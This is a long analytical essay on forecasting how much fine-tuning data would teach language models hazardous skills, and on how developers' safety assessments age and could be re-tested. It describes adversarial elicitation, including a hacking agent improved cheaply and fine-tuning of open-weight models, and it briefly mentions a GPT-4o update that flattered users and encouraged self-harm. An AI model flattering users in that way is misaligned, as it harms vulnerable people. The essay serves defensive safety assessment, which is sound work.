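The predictions in the table use all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. To find how far ahead the method works, the team removed the strongest checkpoints one at a time and repeated the forecast. The last column compares the computation used to train the weakest set that still gave a successful forecast with the computation used to train the first checkpoint past the emergence point.

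The forecast put emergence slightly too early on the first three benchmarks and too late on CoLA. A late forecast is the more dangerous mistake in a safety assessment, because the skill appears in a model that the assessor expected to lack it.

The method's forecasts can be badly wrong without warning. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The 90% interval for that error ran from 0.858 to 1.800 nats, which excludes zero, so the method's uncertainty estimate did not reveal the mistake. On MMLU, removing four checkpoints gave an error of 2.3 nats, larger than the loss being predicted. GSM8K had one failed forecast between two successful ones. Three of its checkpoints were already slightly past the emergence point, though all scored below 3%.

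Snell and colleagues could tell which forecasts had failed because the stronger models already existed. An assessor forecasting a new skill can't check forecasts this way, and shouldn't count on more advance warning than the table shows.

The team also made one forecast that they could not check. APPS is a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three on varying amounts of data, the team predicted that emergence would come about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They converted this into a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion.

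The forecast applies to a larger LLaMA 2 pretrained on the same 2 trillion tokens, and no such model exists to test it. That data reportedly wasn't selected for programming, so a developer who added more code could probably reach the emergence point with a smaller model.

### From an emergence point to a number of examples

Snell and colleagues choose a number of examples and predict which models will succeed. An adversary with a particular model has the opposite question, which is how many examples it needs. Reversing the law to answer it is an inference from their work, not a use that they propose or test. The model is exactly at the emergence point when E(D) = L, so

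D = exp(((L − C) / k)^(1/α))

With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, the number of examples falls quickly as the loss improves.

| Pretraining loss (nats) | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | 403 |
| 1.95 | 148 |
| 1.90 | 55 |
| 1.85 | 20 |

An adversary with 100 examples has too few to teach the second model the skill but more than enough to teach the third, which is only 0.05 nats better.

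The same steepness magnifies errors. With these constants, an error of 0.1 nats, which still counts as a success in the paper, changes the estimated number of examples by a factor of e², or about seven. If the estimate is 55, the true number could be 7 or 403. The errors on the four benchmarks were smaller, from 0.003 to 0.064 nats, and would change the estimate by between 6% and a factor of 3.6. The effect shrinks as k grows, so if k were 0.1, an error of 0.1 nats would change the estimate only 2.7-fold.

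The shape of the curve adds more uncertainty. Suppose α is 2 instead of 1, and k is 0.0083 so that today's model, with a loss of 2.0, still needs 403 examples. The next model, with a loss of 1.85, then needs 70 examples instead of 20, more than three times as many.

These figures also cover only getting above chance, but an adversary needs a skill that works. To reach a success level p, the model needs enough examples to make E(D) = L + (p − B) / A. With a slope of 200 percentage points per nat, scoring 20 points above chance takes another 0.1 nats, so the model with a loss of 1.9 needs 403 examples instead of 55. The 403 figure assumes that accuracy keeps rising in a straight line, but the team chose the bent line to locate the bend, not to predict scores beyond it.

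The reversed law assumes no minimum data requirement beyond a single example, which is the value D falls to when L reaches C. If a skill does require more than that at any model size, the law could forecast that the required data will fall within a budget when it never will. The law is most reliable for dataset sizes within the range already tested on the same series of models, because there it interpolates between measurements instead of extrapolating beyond them.

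### The interval in which a skill can be taught

The teachable interval is the range of model strength in which a model lacks a skill but an adversary's data budget is enough to teach it. It begins where the required data falls to the budget and ends where models show the skill without fine-tuning.

In the toy example, an adversary with 148 examples can first teach the skill to a model with a loss of 1.95 nats. For an ordinary test with five examples in the prompt, the law predicts emergence at 1.78 nats. The teachable interval therefore runs from 1.95 down to 1.78 nats.

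Suppose an assessor gives every model both the ordinary test and a fine-tuning test with 148 examples. A model with a loss of 2.0 fails both, and one with a loss of 1.75 passes both. Only a model whose loss is inside the interval, such as 1.9, fails the ordinary test but passes after fine-tuning. Outside the interval, the two tests give the same result, so the extra work of fine-tuning adds no warning.

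An assessor who has more examples than the adversary can tell in advance that the interval is approaching. With 1,000 examples, the toy law puts the emergence point at 2.05 nats. A model with a loss of 2.0 would pass after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples but fail after fine-tuning on 148, which shows that the skill is nearly within the adversary's reach.

The interval can be narrow. Snell and colleagues read the LLaMA 2 losses from a published graph. With the same number of pretraining tokens, loss fell from 1.75 nats at 7 billion parameters to 1.5 at 70 billion. If losses fall at that rate, the toy interval of 0.17 nats covers a 4.8-fold increase in model size, and the interval for an adversary with only 20 examples covers a 1.9-fold increase.

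A developer whose next model is five times larger could skip either interval, going from a model too weak for the adversary to teach to one that already has the skill. Testing checkpoints during pretraining would reduce this risk, because the loss passes through the interval as it falls.

### Four times the computation in months

The training computation of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. The advance notice on the four benchmarks is about eleven months for MMLU, ten for GSM8K, six for CoLA and five for CommonsenseQA.

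Other growth rates give longer estimates. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace a fourfold increase takes 18 months. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which would give 12 and 15 months. The fivefold figure fits best because Snell and colleagues measured their lead in training computation, and the other figures cover more than training.

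The real notice would probably be shorter. Better data and training methods also lower the loss, so models can reach an emergence point before their computation has grown fourfold. An assessor also needs time to fine-tune many checkpoints and analyse the results.

A more basic problem with using this lead as a warning is that the forecast is for the end of the teachable interval, when models show the skill without fine-tuning. If the interval spans a 4.8-fold increase in computation, as in the toy example, then by the time models reach a quarter of the computation at its end and the forecast can be made, the adversary can already teach the skill. Forecasting the start of the interval requires a larger dataset than the adversary's. In the toy example, a model that just passes with 1,000 examples comes about six months before one that needs only 148, if computation grows fivefold a year and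 goes entirely into larger models.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes decisions may need far more than a fourfold lead. They note that OpenAI predicted scores with a thousandth of the computation, though for a skill that had already begun to improve. If computation grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold lead is more than four years.

### How to measure required data

Measuring the required data for a model that already exists avoids most of these assumptions. The experiments covered so far suggest the following procedure.

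1. Choose a harmless stand-in task that resembles the hazardous skill, and fix the success level on new problems before training begins.
2. Take several models or checkpoints from one family, with the same kind of pretraining data.
3. Fine-tune each on a series of datasets, each half the size of the last, and add more sizes near the point where the model starts to succeed.
4. Tune the training settings separately for each model, and at several dataset sizes.
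5. Repeat each run with different random selections of examples.
6. Record the smallest dataset that reaches the success level, and how much it varies between runs.

The stand-in is necessary partly because examples of hazardous skills are scarce. It should resemble the real task in how much a model must already know and how many steps it must combine, because a stand-in that is too easy would lead to an underestimate of the data required.

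Random variation can easily hide a change in required data. When Je and Raffel repeated their fine-tuning runs with new random seeds, the median difference in accuracy was two to three percentage points with 500 examples or fewer. In their original runs, going from 50 to 100 examples raised the median accuracy by about three points. A single unlucky run could therefore make a model appear to need twice as much data.

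Snell and colleagues drew two random subsets of the fine-tuning data at each size. Forecasts from one set of subsets missed the emergence point by 0.244 nats on MMLU and 1.557 nats on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from the other set missed by 0.073 and 0.035 nats.

Pretraining is random too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models with different random starting parameters acquire the same skill at different points in training. Larger models acquire skills earlier and more often, but assessors who compare only one model of each size could still mistake luck for an effect of scale. Repeating pretraining is feasible for small models at least.

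Badly tuned settings can create a false trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many different settings. No scaling law was visible when they used the best of four settings at each size, and an accurate one appeared only when they used the best of 256. The smallest models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

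Those results are for pretraining and may not hold for fine-tuning. But if small models are also harder to fine-tune well, using the same settings for every model would make the small ones look worse than they are. The required data would then seem to fall faster with scale than it does.

The forecast also depends on when the assessor stops training. Snell and colleagues found that on some small CoLA datasets, the task score kept improving after the model had begun to overfit. An assessor who stopped when the validation loss was lowest would have overestimated the data needed.

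The training method also matters, as *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows with a harmless invented skill. The task was to apply two operations in sequence to a string of five digits. One operation rotated the string and the other added three to its first digit. Qu taught three models, each with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, only the first operation, then fine-tuned them on examples that combined both.

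After 100 combined examples, none of the models solved any test problem, and reinforcement learning didn't help. After 300 examples, they still solved at most 0.5% of the problems on a single attempt, but reinforcement learning then raised this to between 17% and 40%. An assessor who tested the models only after supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that 300 examples were nearly useless.

Models that already knew both operations needed fewer combined examples. With 100 such examples, followed by reinforcement learning, the three models solved 31%, 45% and 98%. This supports the earlier suggestion that an adversary could teach the parts of a skill from plentiful material and save the rare examples for teaching the model to combine those parts.

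Qu also sampled each model 64 times per problem to try to predict which ones reinforcement learning would improve. Most models that never succeeded also failed to learn. The exception was a Gemma model that knew both operations but had seen no combinations of them. It solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reached 48% after reinforcement learning. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and these successes seem to have been enough for learning to start. A failed sampling test is therefore weak evidence that training will fail.

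### An estimate from 32 labelled examples

The full procedure takes many training runs and a large dataset. In December 2025, Je and Raffel proposed a method that uses only 32 labelled examples to estimate how much data a model needs, without fine-tuning the model.

They first run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled problems and pick the 10% on which it is least confident. They label 32 of these and calculate a gradient for each, the change to the parameters that would most quickly lower the loss on that example. Then they compare every pair of gradients by cosine similarity and take the median similarity. If most examples would push the parameters in similar directions, learning from one should help with the others, and the model should need less data.

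A straight-line formula converts the median similarity, s, into a measure of data efficiency, a. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in their main experiment, the fitted values give

a = 0.545 · s + 0.310

The measure is the average height of their rescaled learning curve, which runs from 0 to 1, between zero and 5,000 examples, with dataset size on a logarithmic scale. A value near 1 means that a few examples are enough. The estimated number of examples for a rescaled score of y is then

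n = 5,000^(y^(a / (1 − a)))

The median similarity across the 30 tasks was 0.126, so *a* is about 0.38. Closing 70% of the gap to the best attainable score would then take about 950 examples.

The method's average error of 8.6% means an error of 0.086 in a, which ranges from 0 to 1, not an error of 8.6% in the number of examples. In the calculation above, an error of that size in either direction would change the estimate from 950 examples to about 520 or 1,550. That is accurate enough to plan a first experiment. The rejected alternatives, based on the model's confidence or the size of its gradients, had errors of about 13%.

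The method has limits that matter for hazardous skills. It assumes that the model can reach its best attainable score within 5,000 examples, so it can't identify a skill that the model will never learn from that much data. The constants also differ between models, so each new model needs its own calibration on tasks whose full learning curve is already known. Most of the tasks were classification or multiple choice, and nobody has shown that the method works on long practical projects.

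The method also estimates data requirements only for the current model, not for later ones. An assessor could apply it to a series of models and look for a trend, but would have to calibrate it for each. It seems most useful for choosing which skills to measure properly, because it requires few labels.

### Reasoning models and agents

Snell and colleagues studied models from before reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning became common. Researchers have since found that pretraining measurements can predict results after such training, but they have mostly predicted how good a model will become rather than how few examples it needs.

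In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess as a test case. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between low loss and puzzle performance (1 means the two orderings match perfectly) rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more reinforcement learning. Fourteen checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern.

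This supports using pretraining loss as the measure of strength in the emergence law, even for reasoning. But Shen and colleagues fitted their law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and left out the hardest ones, which the models rarely solved, so their results provide little evidence about skills that have yet to emerge. They also varied the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning, not the number of distinct puzzles.

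*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early pretraining checkpoints and found that repeated sampling helped predict the results, since checkpoints that solved more problems within a fixed number of attempts generally also did better after training. As with Qu's Gemma model, this method is least reliable when the initial success rate is close to zero, which is when an assessor most needs it.

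A smoother measure might help there. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used models with at most 1 billion parameters to predict how larger ones would score on reasoning tests. They measured the small models' loss on reasoning written by leading models and gave more weight to the parts that mattered for the task. The results correlated well with the scores of models with up to 32 billion parameters. For a hazardous skill, an assessor would need perhaps only a small amount of expert reasoning on which to measure the loss.

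Even ordinary skills don't always improve predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. A forecast that assumes one bend followed by a steady rise will fit some skills badly.

Forecasting is harder still for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well when a model has to combine many skills, and their law depends on fine-tuning producing a visible improvement. *APTBench* (2025), which tests base models for the skills that agents need, found a clear gap between a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more. It also found large differences between models of similar size, which it attributes mainly to their pretraining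 data. A parameter threshold found in one model family may therefore not hold in another.

Forecasts for agents also have to specify how much work goes into elicitation, because it can change the predicted success rate substantially. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that at the beginning of 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of a set of real software problems and the best agents would solve 87%.

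*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to test the emergence law. Its developers took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps of pretraining, gave each the same further training, and measured how well it used tools. A formula based on 20 ordinary test scores predicted the results for checkpoints left out of the fit, although these came from the same pretraining mix as the others. Repeating this with several amounts of further training data could show whether the emergence point for tool use moves as it did for examination questions and school mathematics.

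## When an earlier safety assessment stops holding

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a hazardous skill, but a model that is already public keeps the same size and pretraining unless its developer replaces the weights. The amount of data needed to teach it the skill can still fall as people find better training methods, choose better examples or build better tools around it. Adversaries can also get more data, for example when a laboratory publishes a relevant dataset.

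Developers need to test a new model because its scale may have reduced the amount of data needed to fine-tune a hazardous skill, and to re-test an old one because outsiders may have learned to do more with it. Forecasts based on pretraining loss, such as the emergence law, help only with new models, since a released model's pretraining loss no longer changes.

Scale can still affect an old model indirectly. A stronger model can write training examples for a weaker one, which gives an adversary more data for fine-tuning. It can also make the weaker one irrelevant, because an adversary will use whichever available model is easiest to fine-tune. If a newer open-weight model needs 300 examples, it hardly matters that an older one still needs 5,000. Re-testing an old model is most useful while it is among the strongest that an adversary can get.

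### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a skill takes 5,000 examples to teach when a model comes out, and an adversary can gather 500. If better methods halve the required data every six months, it falls to 2,500 after six months, 1,250 after a year and 500 after about 20 months. In general, the margin lasts

T = h · log₂(R / B)

where R is the required data at release, B is the adversary's data budget and h is the halving time. The table applies this to the same tenfold margin. The last column assumes that the adversary's budget also doubles every year.

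| Halving time of required data | Margin lasts, fixed budget | Margin lasts, growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | 40 months | 20 months |
| 24 months | 80 months | 27 months |

With a fixed budget, how long the margin lasts varies eightfold across these halving times, so an assessor who doesn't know the halving time can't say whether it will last one year or six. The growing budget matters most when methods improve slowly.

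The six-month halving time is an assumption. To measure the actual time, researchers would have to fine-tune one unchanged model to the same success level using the best methods from several different years, and count the examples needed each time. The experiments covered so far mostly compare methods at a single date, so they show the size of individual improvements, some of which are large. An assessor who used each problem once, then read that Tan and colleagues could reuse problems up to 25 times, might have to cut the estimate 25-fold, which is more than the margin in the example.

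If progress comes in jumps like that, an average halving time is a poor guide for any one model. The required data could stay at 5,000 for a year and a half and then drop below 500 in a week.

The margin is also shorter if the first measurement overestimated how many examples the skill required. If the assessor's training method needed twice as many examples as the best one available, the skill required only 2,500 examples at release, and the margin lasts 14 months instead of 20. Each factor of two shortens the margin by one halving time. Random variation between runs can make the estimate too high or too low, but a weak training method always makes the margin look longer than it is.

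The required data may also stop falling. Learning the secret ranking of 100 symbols takes at least about 525 comparisons with any training method, so an adversary with 500 would always fall just short. A calculation that assumes a constant halving time could therefore raise a false alarm about a skill that consists largely of facts missing from pretraining.

### A fixed agent and $36 of computing

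People can get more out of a model after its developer has stopped working on it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more, using an agent that combined an open-weight Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and software that let it run commands and read the results. On 36 test puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students, the agent solved 58% on average at the first attempt. The paper then allowed an imagined adversary eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The most effective use of that time raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

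The team tried five kinds of improvement. The agent could make more attempts at a puzzle or take more steps in each attempt. The model could rewrite its own instructions after a failure, redesign the software around it, or train on its own successful solutions. Rewriting the instructions helped most, so the headline figure doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning result is still relevant to data budgets. In a single run, the agent worked through 54 practice puzzles and produced 33 successful solutions. After five training passes over those solutions, the model did consistently better on the test puzzles, whether it had one attempt or several. Ten passes made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

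The model produced those 33 examples itself, and an automatic check picked out the ones that worked. When a skill can be checked this way, an adversary needs practice problems and a model that sometimes solves them, but may not need an expert. An assessor who counted only the solutions that an adversary could write or buy would underestimate how much training data the adversary could get.

The baseline for the 40% figure is the success rate on one attempt, while the improved figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts worked. That comparison is fair when failed attempts have no consequences, but an attacker on a live network has to prepare in advance. Wei and colleagues found that such preparation, including fine-tuning, tends to take more computation. The test set was also small, and the puzzles were easy by professional standards.

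The study doesn't measure how quickly an assessment becomes outdated either. All five kinds of improvement were possible when the team began, so an assessor who used them then would have recorded the higher score. But assessors had mostly not used them. Wei and colleagues list seven earlier studies and assessments, including OpenAI's of o3 and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the seven had the model rewrite its instructions, train on its own solutions or redesign its software.

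The evidence that safety assessments age is therefore indirect, but good. The agent improved a lot for the price of a restaurant meal, with no change to its weights. A method invented a year after release would have the same effect, and the original assessor could not have included it. The imagined adversary also had no outside help, but real adversaries could add a web browser, use reinforcement learning or bring in examples from experts.

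### What developers have committed to

Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including older ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. Each report has to document capability tests for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require those tests to be new, so several reports could rely on results from an old model's release.

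The policy doesn't specify a fine-tuning test or a data budget. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, it does describe an adversary, such as a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top international universities. An assessor could use that description to estimate how many examples such a team could write, but Anthropic doesn't do this. Outsiders also have limited means of checking what the company reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, describes the risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

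Earlier versions of the policy set triggers for retesting. From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for more efficient methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. The first trigger applied to new models, while the second was closer to a regular schedule for retesting models that had finished pretraining. The current policy has neither trigger.

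OpenAI relies more on events to decide when to reassess a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it makes a new assessment if a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, undermines the earlier assessment. Testers try to match what an attacker could get out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it if the weights will be public. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it will review its tests as methods improve. It sets no date for that review and doesn't specify how much data testers should use for fine-tuning.

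Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised this version because it no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. The criticism applies more strongly to hosted models, because the testing still includes fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, schedules a decision every six months on whether to update the safety report on OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code of practice.

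The first exemption could excuse almost any released model from an update, depending on how OpenAI interprets "capabilities". If the word means what the model can do as it stands, a model with fixed weights never changes enough to need an update. If it includes what an outsider could teach the model with 500 examples, a new training method could suddenly make an update necessary. A separate rule may cover a new training method, because OpenAI also updates a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. But the rule's examples are further training, new uses of the model and serious incidents, and the first seems to mean training by OpenAI itself.

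The same document commits OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release may no longer hold. A data threshold would fit naturally among these conditions. For instance, OpenAI could write that its conclusion depends on a skill taking more than 2,000 examples to teach.

The EU code counts fine-tuning as elicitation, but its description of an attacker's resources leaves out training data. California's SB-1047 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have gone further in that it covered fine-tuned versions of a model up to a set amount of computation, as Wei and colleagues point out. But that limit would be of little use in assessing a skill for which computation is cheap and training examples are rare.

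OpenAI's rules may change soon. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September it was still developing a framework for safety cases (structured arguments that a risk is acceptable), according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

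OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, and attributed the change to further evidence and tests.

### Models that nobody can recall

If OpenAI or Anthropic found in a new test that 500 examples were enough to teach a hosted model a hazardous skill, the company could close its fine-tuning service, screen customers' training data more strictly or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies that people have already downloaded.

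*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the larger of its two open-weight gpt-oss models, which had more than three million downloads a month by the time of the paper.

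Hosted and open-weight models therefore need different safety margins. Suppose again that the data needed to fine-tune the skill halves every six months. If a developer re-tests a hosted model every six months and takes another three to respond, the margin has to cover nine months, and a factor of about three is enough. If people use an open-weight model for five years, the margin has to cover ten halvings, a factor of 1,024. To keep the skill out of reach of an adversary with 500 examples for that long, fine-tuning it would have to require 512,000 examples at release. With a halving time of a year, the factor drops to 32 and the requirement to 16,000.

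Few models could pass the stricter test for every skill. The calculation probably overstates the caution needed, because adversaries will have switched to stronger models well before the five years are up. But those models may also be open-weight, and each will have its own margin.

Size no longer separates open models from closed ones. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web (2026) reported that the French company released the model's weights in October 2026. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes, so fine-tuning a model of this size requires a cluster of chips, which anyone with enough money can rent. If the amount of data needed for fine-tuning keeps falling as models grow, models this large will be among the easiest to teach from a small dataset.

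A hosted model can still be fine-tuned to cause harm. *Open Technical Problems* cites several studies in which researchers got harmful behaviour out of models through the developers' own fine-tuning services. If someone stole the weights, the developer would also lose control of the model. The industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy cover harm from stolen or modified weights. A developer that assumes its weights will stay private may need only a light fine-tuning test, but that test is no longer sufficient once the assumption fails.

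Re-testing an open-weight model still has some value after release. The result can help the developer decide how much margin to require next time, and it can serve as a warning to those who defend against attacks, such as software maintainers. These benefits are weaker than being able to withdraw the model, so developers have a good reason to spend more of the testing budget before an open release than after it.

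### A safety margin at release

The simplest protection is to release a model only if the data needed to fine-tune the hazardous skill exceeds the adversary's data budget by a set factor. OpenAI already applies a looser kind of margin. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

A numerical margin is hard to justify. Anthropic tried to keep a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, between its tested models and its capability thresholds, but dropped it in October 2024. In its account of that year, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. A margin measured in fine-tuning examples would be even harder to justify, because the developer would have to guess the halving time as well as the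 adversary's budget.

Some skills will never become much easier to teach, so a developer who demands a thousandfold margin for every skill will hold back useful models for no benefit. But a small margin gives little protection against a sudden improvement in methods. A margin makes most sense for open weights, where the developer decides only once whether to release, and it should be larger for skills that a model can learn by practising against an automatic check.

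### An expiry date

A developer could instead state that its assessment is valid for, say, six months, and repeat the fine-tuning tests after that. The tests would happen even if nobody had noticed a change in the outside world. An expiry date would also stop the developer from carrying old results from one report to the next without examining them.

Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months, but the company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic says that when one round of tests ran three days late, the results improved because the teams had more time to work on elicitation. Rushing a fine-tuning test is particularly misleading because a badly tuned run makes a model look harder to teach than it is.

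Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a skill is within an adversary's reach, ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer can rerun any test with a surprising result before acting on it, but this adds to the cost of testing, which already grows with every model still in service.

A fixed expiry date is also arbitrary. If assessments expired every six months, a breakthrough the day after a test would go unexamined until the next one, and when little had changed, staff would spend time confirming what everyone expected. For open-weight models, expiry would have no effect by itself, because the model stays available whether or not the developer renews the assessment.

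### Event triggers

Re-testing after particular events focuses effort where something has changed. OpenAI's rules already include changes in how people can use a model among these events. To account for changes in the amount of data needed for fine-tuning, an assessor could add the publication of a large dataset in a hazardous field, a training method that sharply reduces the number of examples needed for ordinary tasks, or a stronger model that can write training examples.

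Someone has to notice the events that trigger a new test, and an adversary who collects data in private will not announce it. The trigger can also miss small improvements. Ten methods that each cut the required data by 20% would together cut it about ninefold, but none alone would look important enough to justify a new test. A trigger sensitive enough to catch them will also go off for many papers whose savings apply only to one benchmark.

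A smaller first test can reduce the number of full measurements needed. OpenAI describes lighter evaluations that it may run at trigger points to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update. For fine-tuning, an assessor could train the old model once with the new method and the adversary's 500 examples, and do the full measurement only if the score rises clearly. For hosted models, this seems the best use of a limited budget, provided the assessor also sets a date for the next full measurement so that small changes can't build up for years.

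### Publishing required data as a curve

All of these proposals work better if the original assessment contains more than a verdict. A developer could publish the model's success rate on new problems after fine-tuning on different numbers of examples, along with the date, the training method and the kind of example used. In a hypothetical case, a model might succeed on 10% of problems after 100 examples, 30% after 500 and 70% after 5,000. A reader who thinks that an adversary could gather 1,000 examples instead of 500 could then roughly estimate how much this matters, without waiting for a new assessment.

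Wei and colleagues published curves of this kind that plot success on hacking puzzles against the computation used to improve the agent. In a later summary, *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei argues that assessments should account for what an adversary can spend and that developers should keep updating them. For skills whose examples are scarce, the horizontal axis would instead show the amount of data.

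Measuring the curve for one skill on one model takes 120 training runs if a developer tests six dataset sizes, with five random selections of examples at each size and four training settings for each selection. The developer could do fewer runs by concentrating on sizes near the adversary's budget, but the results would be less useful to a reader who assumes a different budget.

If a developer publishes a precise curve of how much data each model size needs, an adversary could use it to decide how many examples to collect and which model to choose. Measuring the curve on a harmless stand-in task reduces this risk, but less so the more closely the task resembles the real skill. Developers could send the full curve to a regulator and publish only a range, but outsiders would then have to rely on the company's own account again.

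Readers may also mistake the curve for a guarantee, although it gives only an upper bound based on the methods available on one date. Repeating the measurement every six months on one older open-weight model, with the latest methods, would show how quickly such curves go out of date and would provide the halving time that the other proposals lack. If random variation can double or halve a single estimate, researchers can't distinguish a real halving from noise over one six-month interval, and the first useful answer might take two years. New methods may also help a trillion-parameter model by a different amount than they help an older one, so researchers would need to replace the reference model from time to time and measure both the old and new models during an overlap period.
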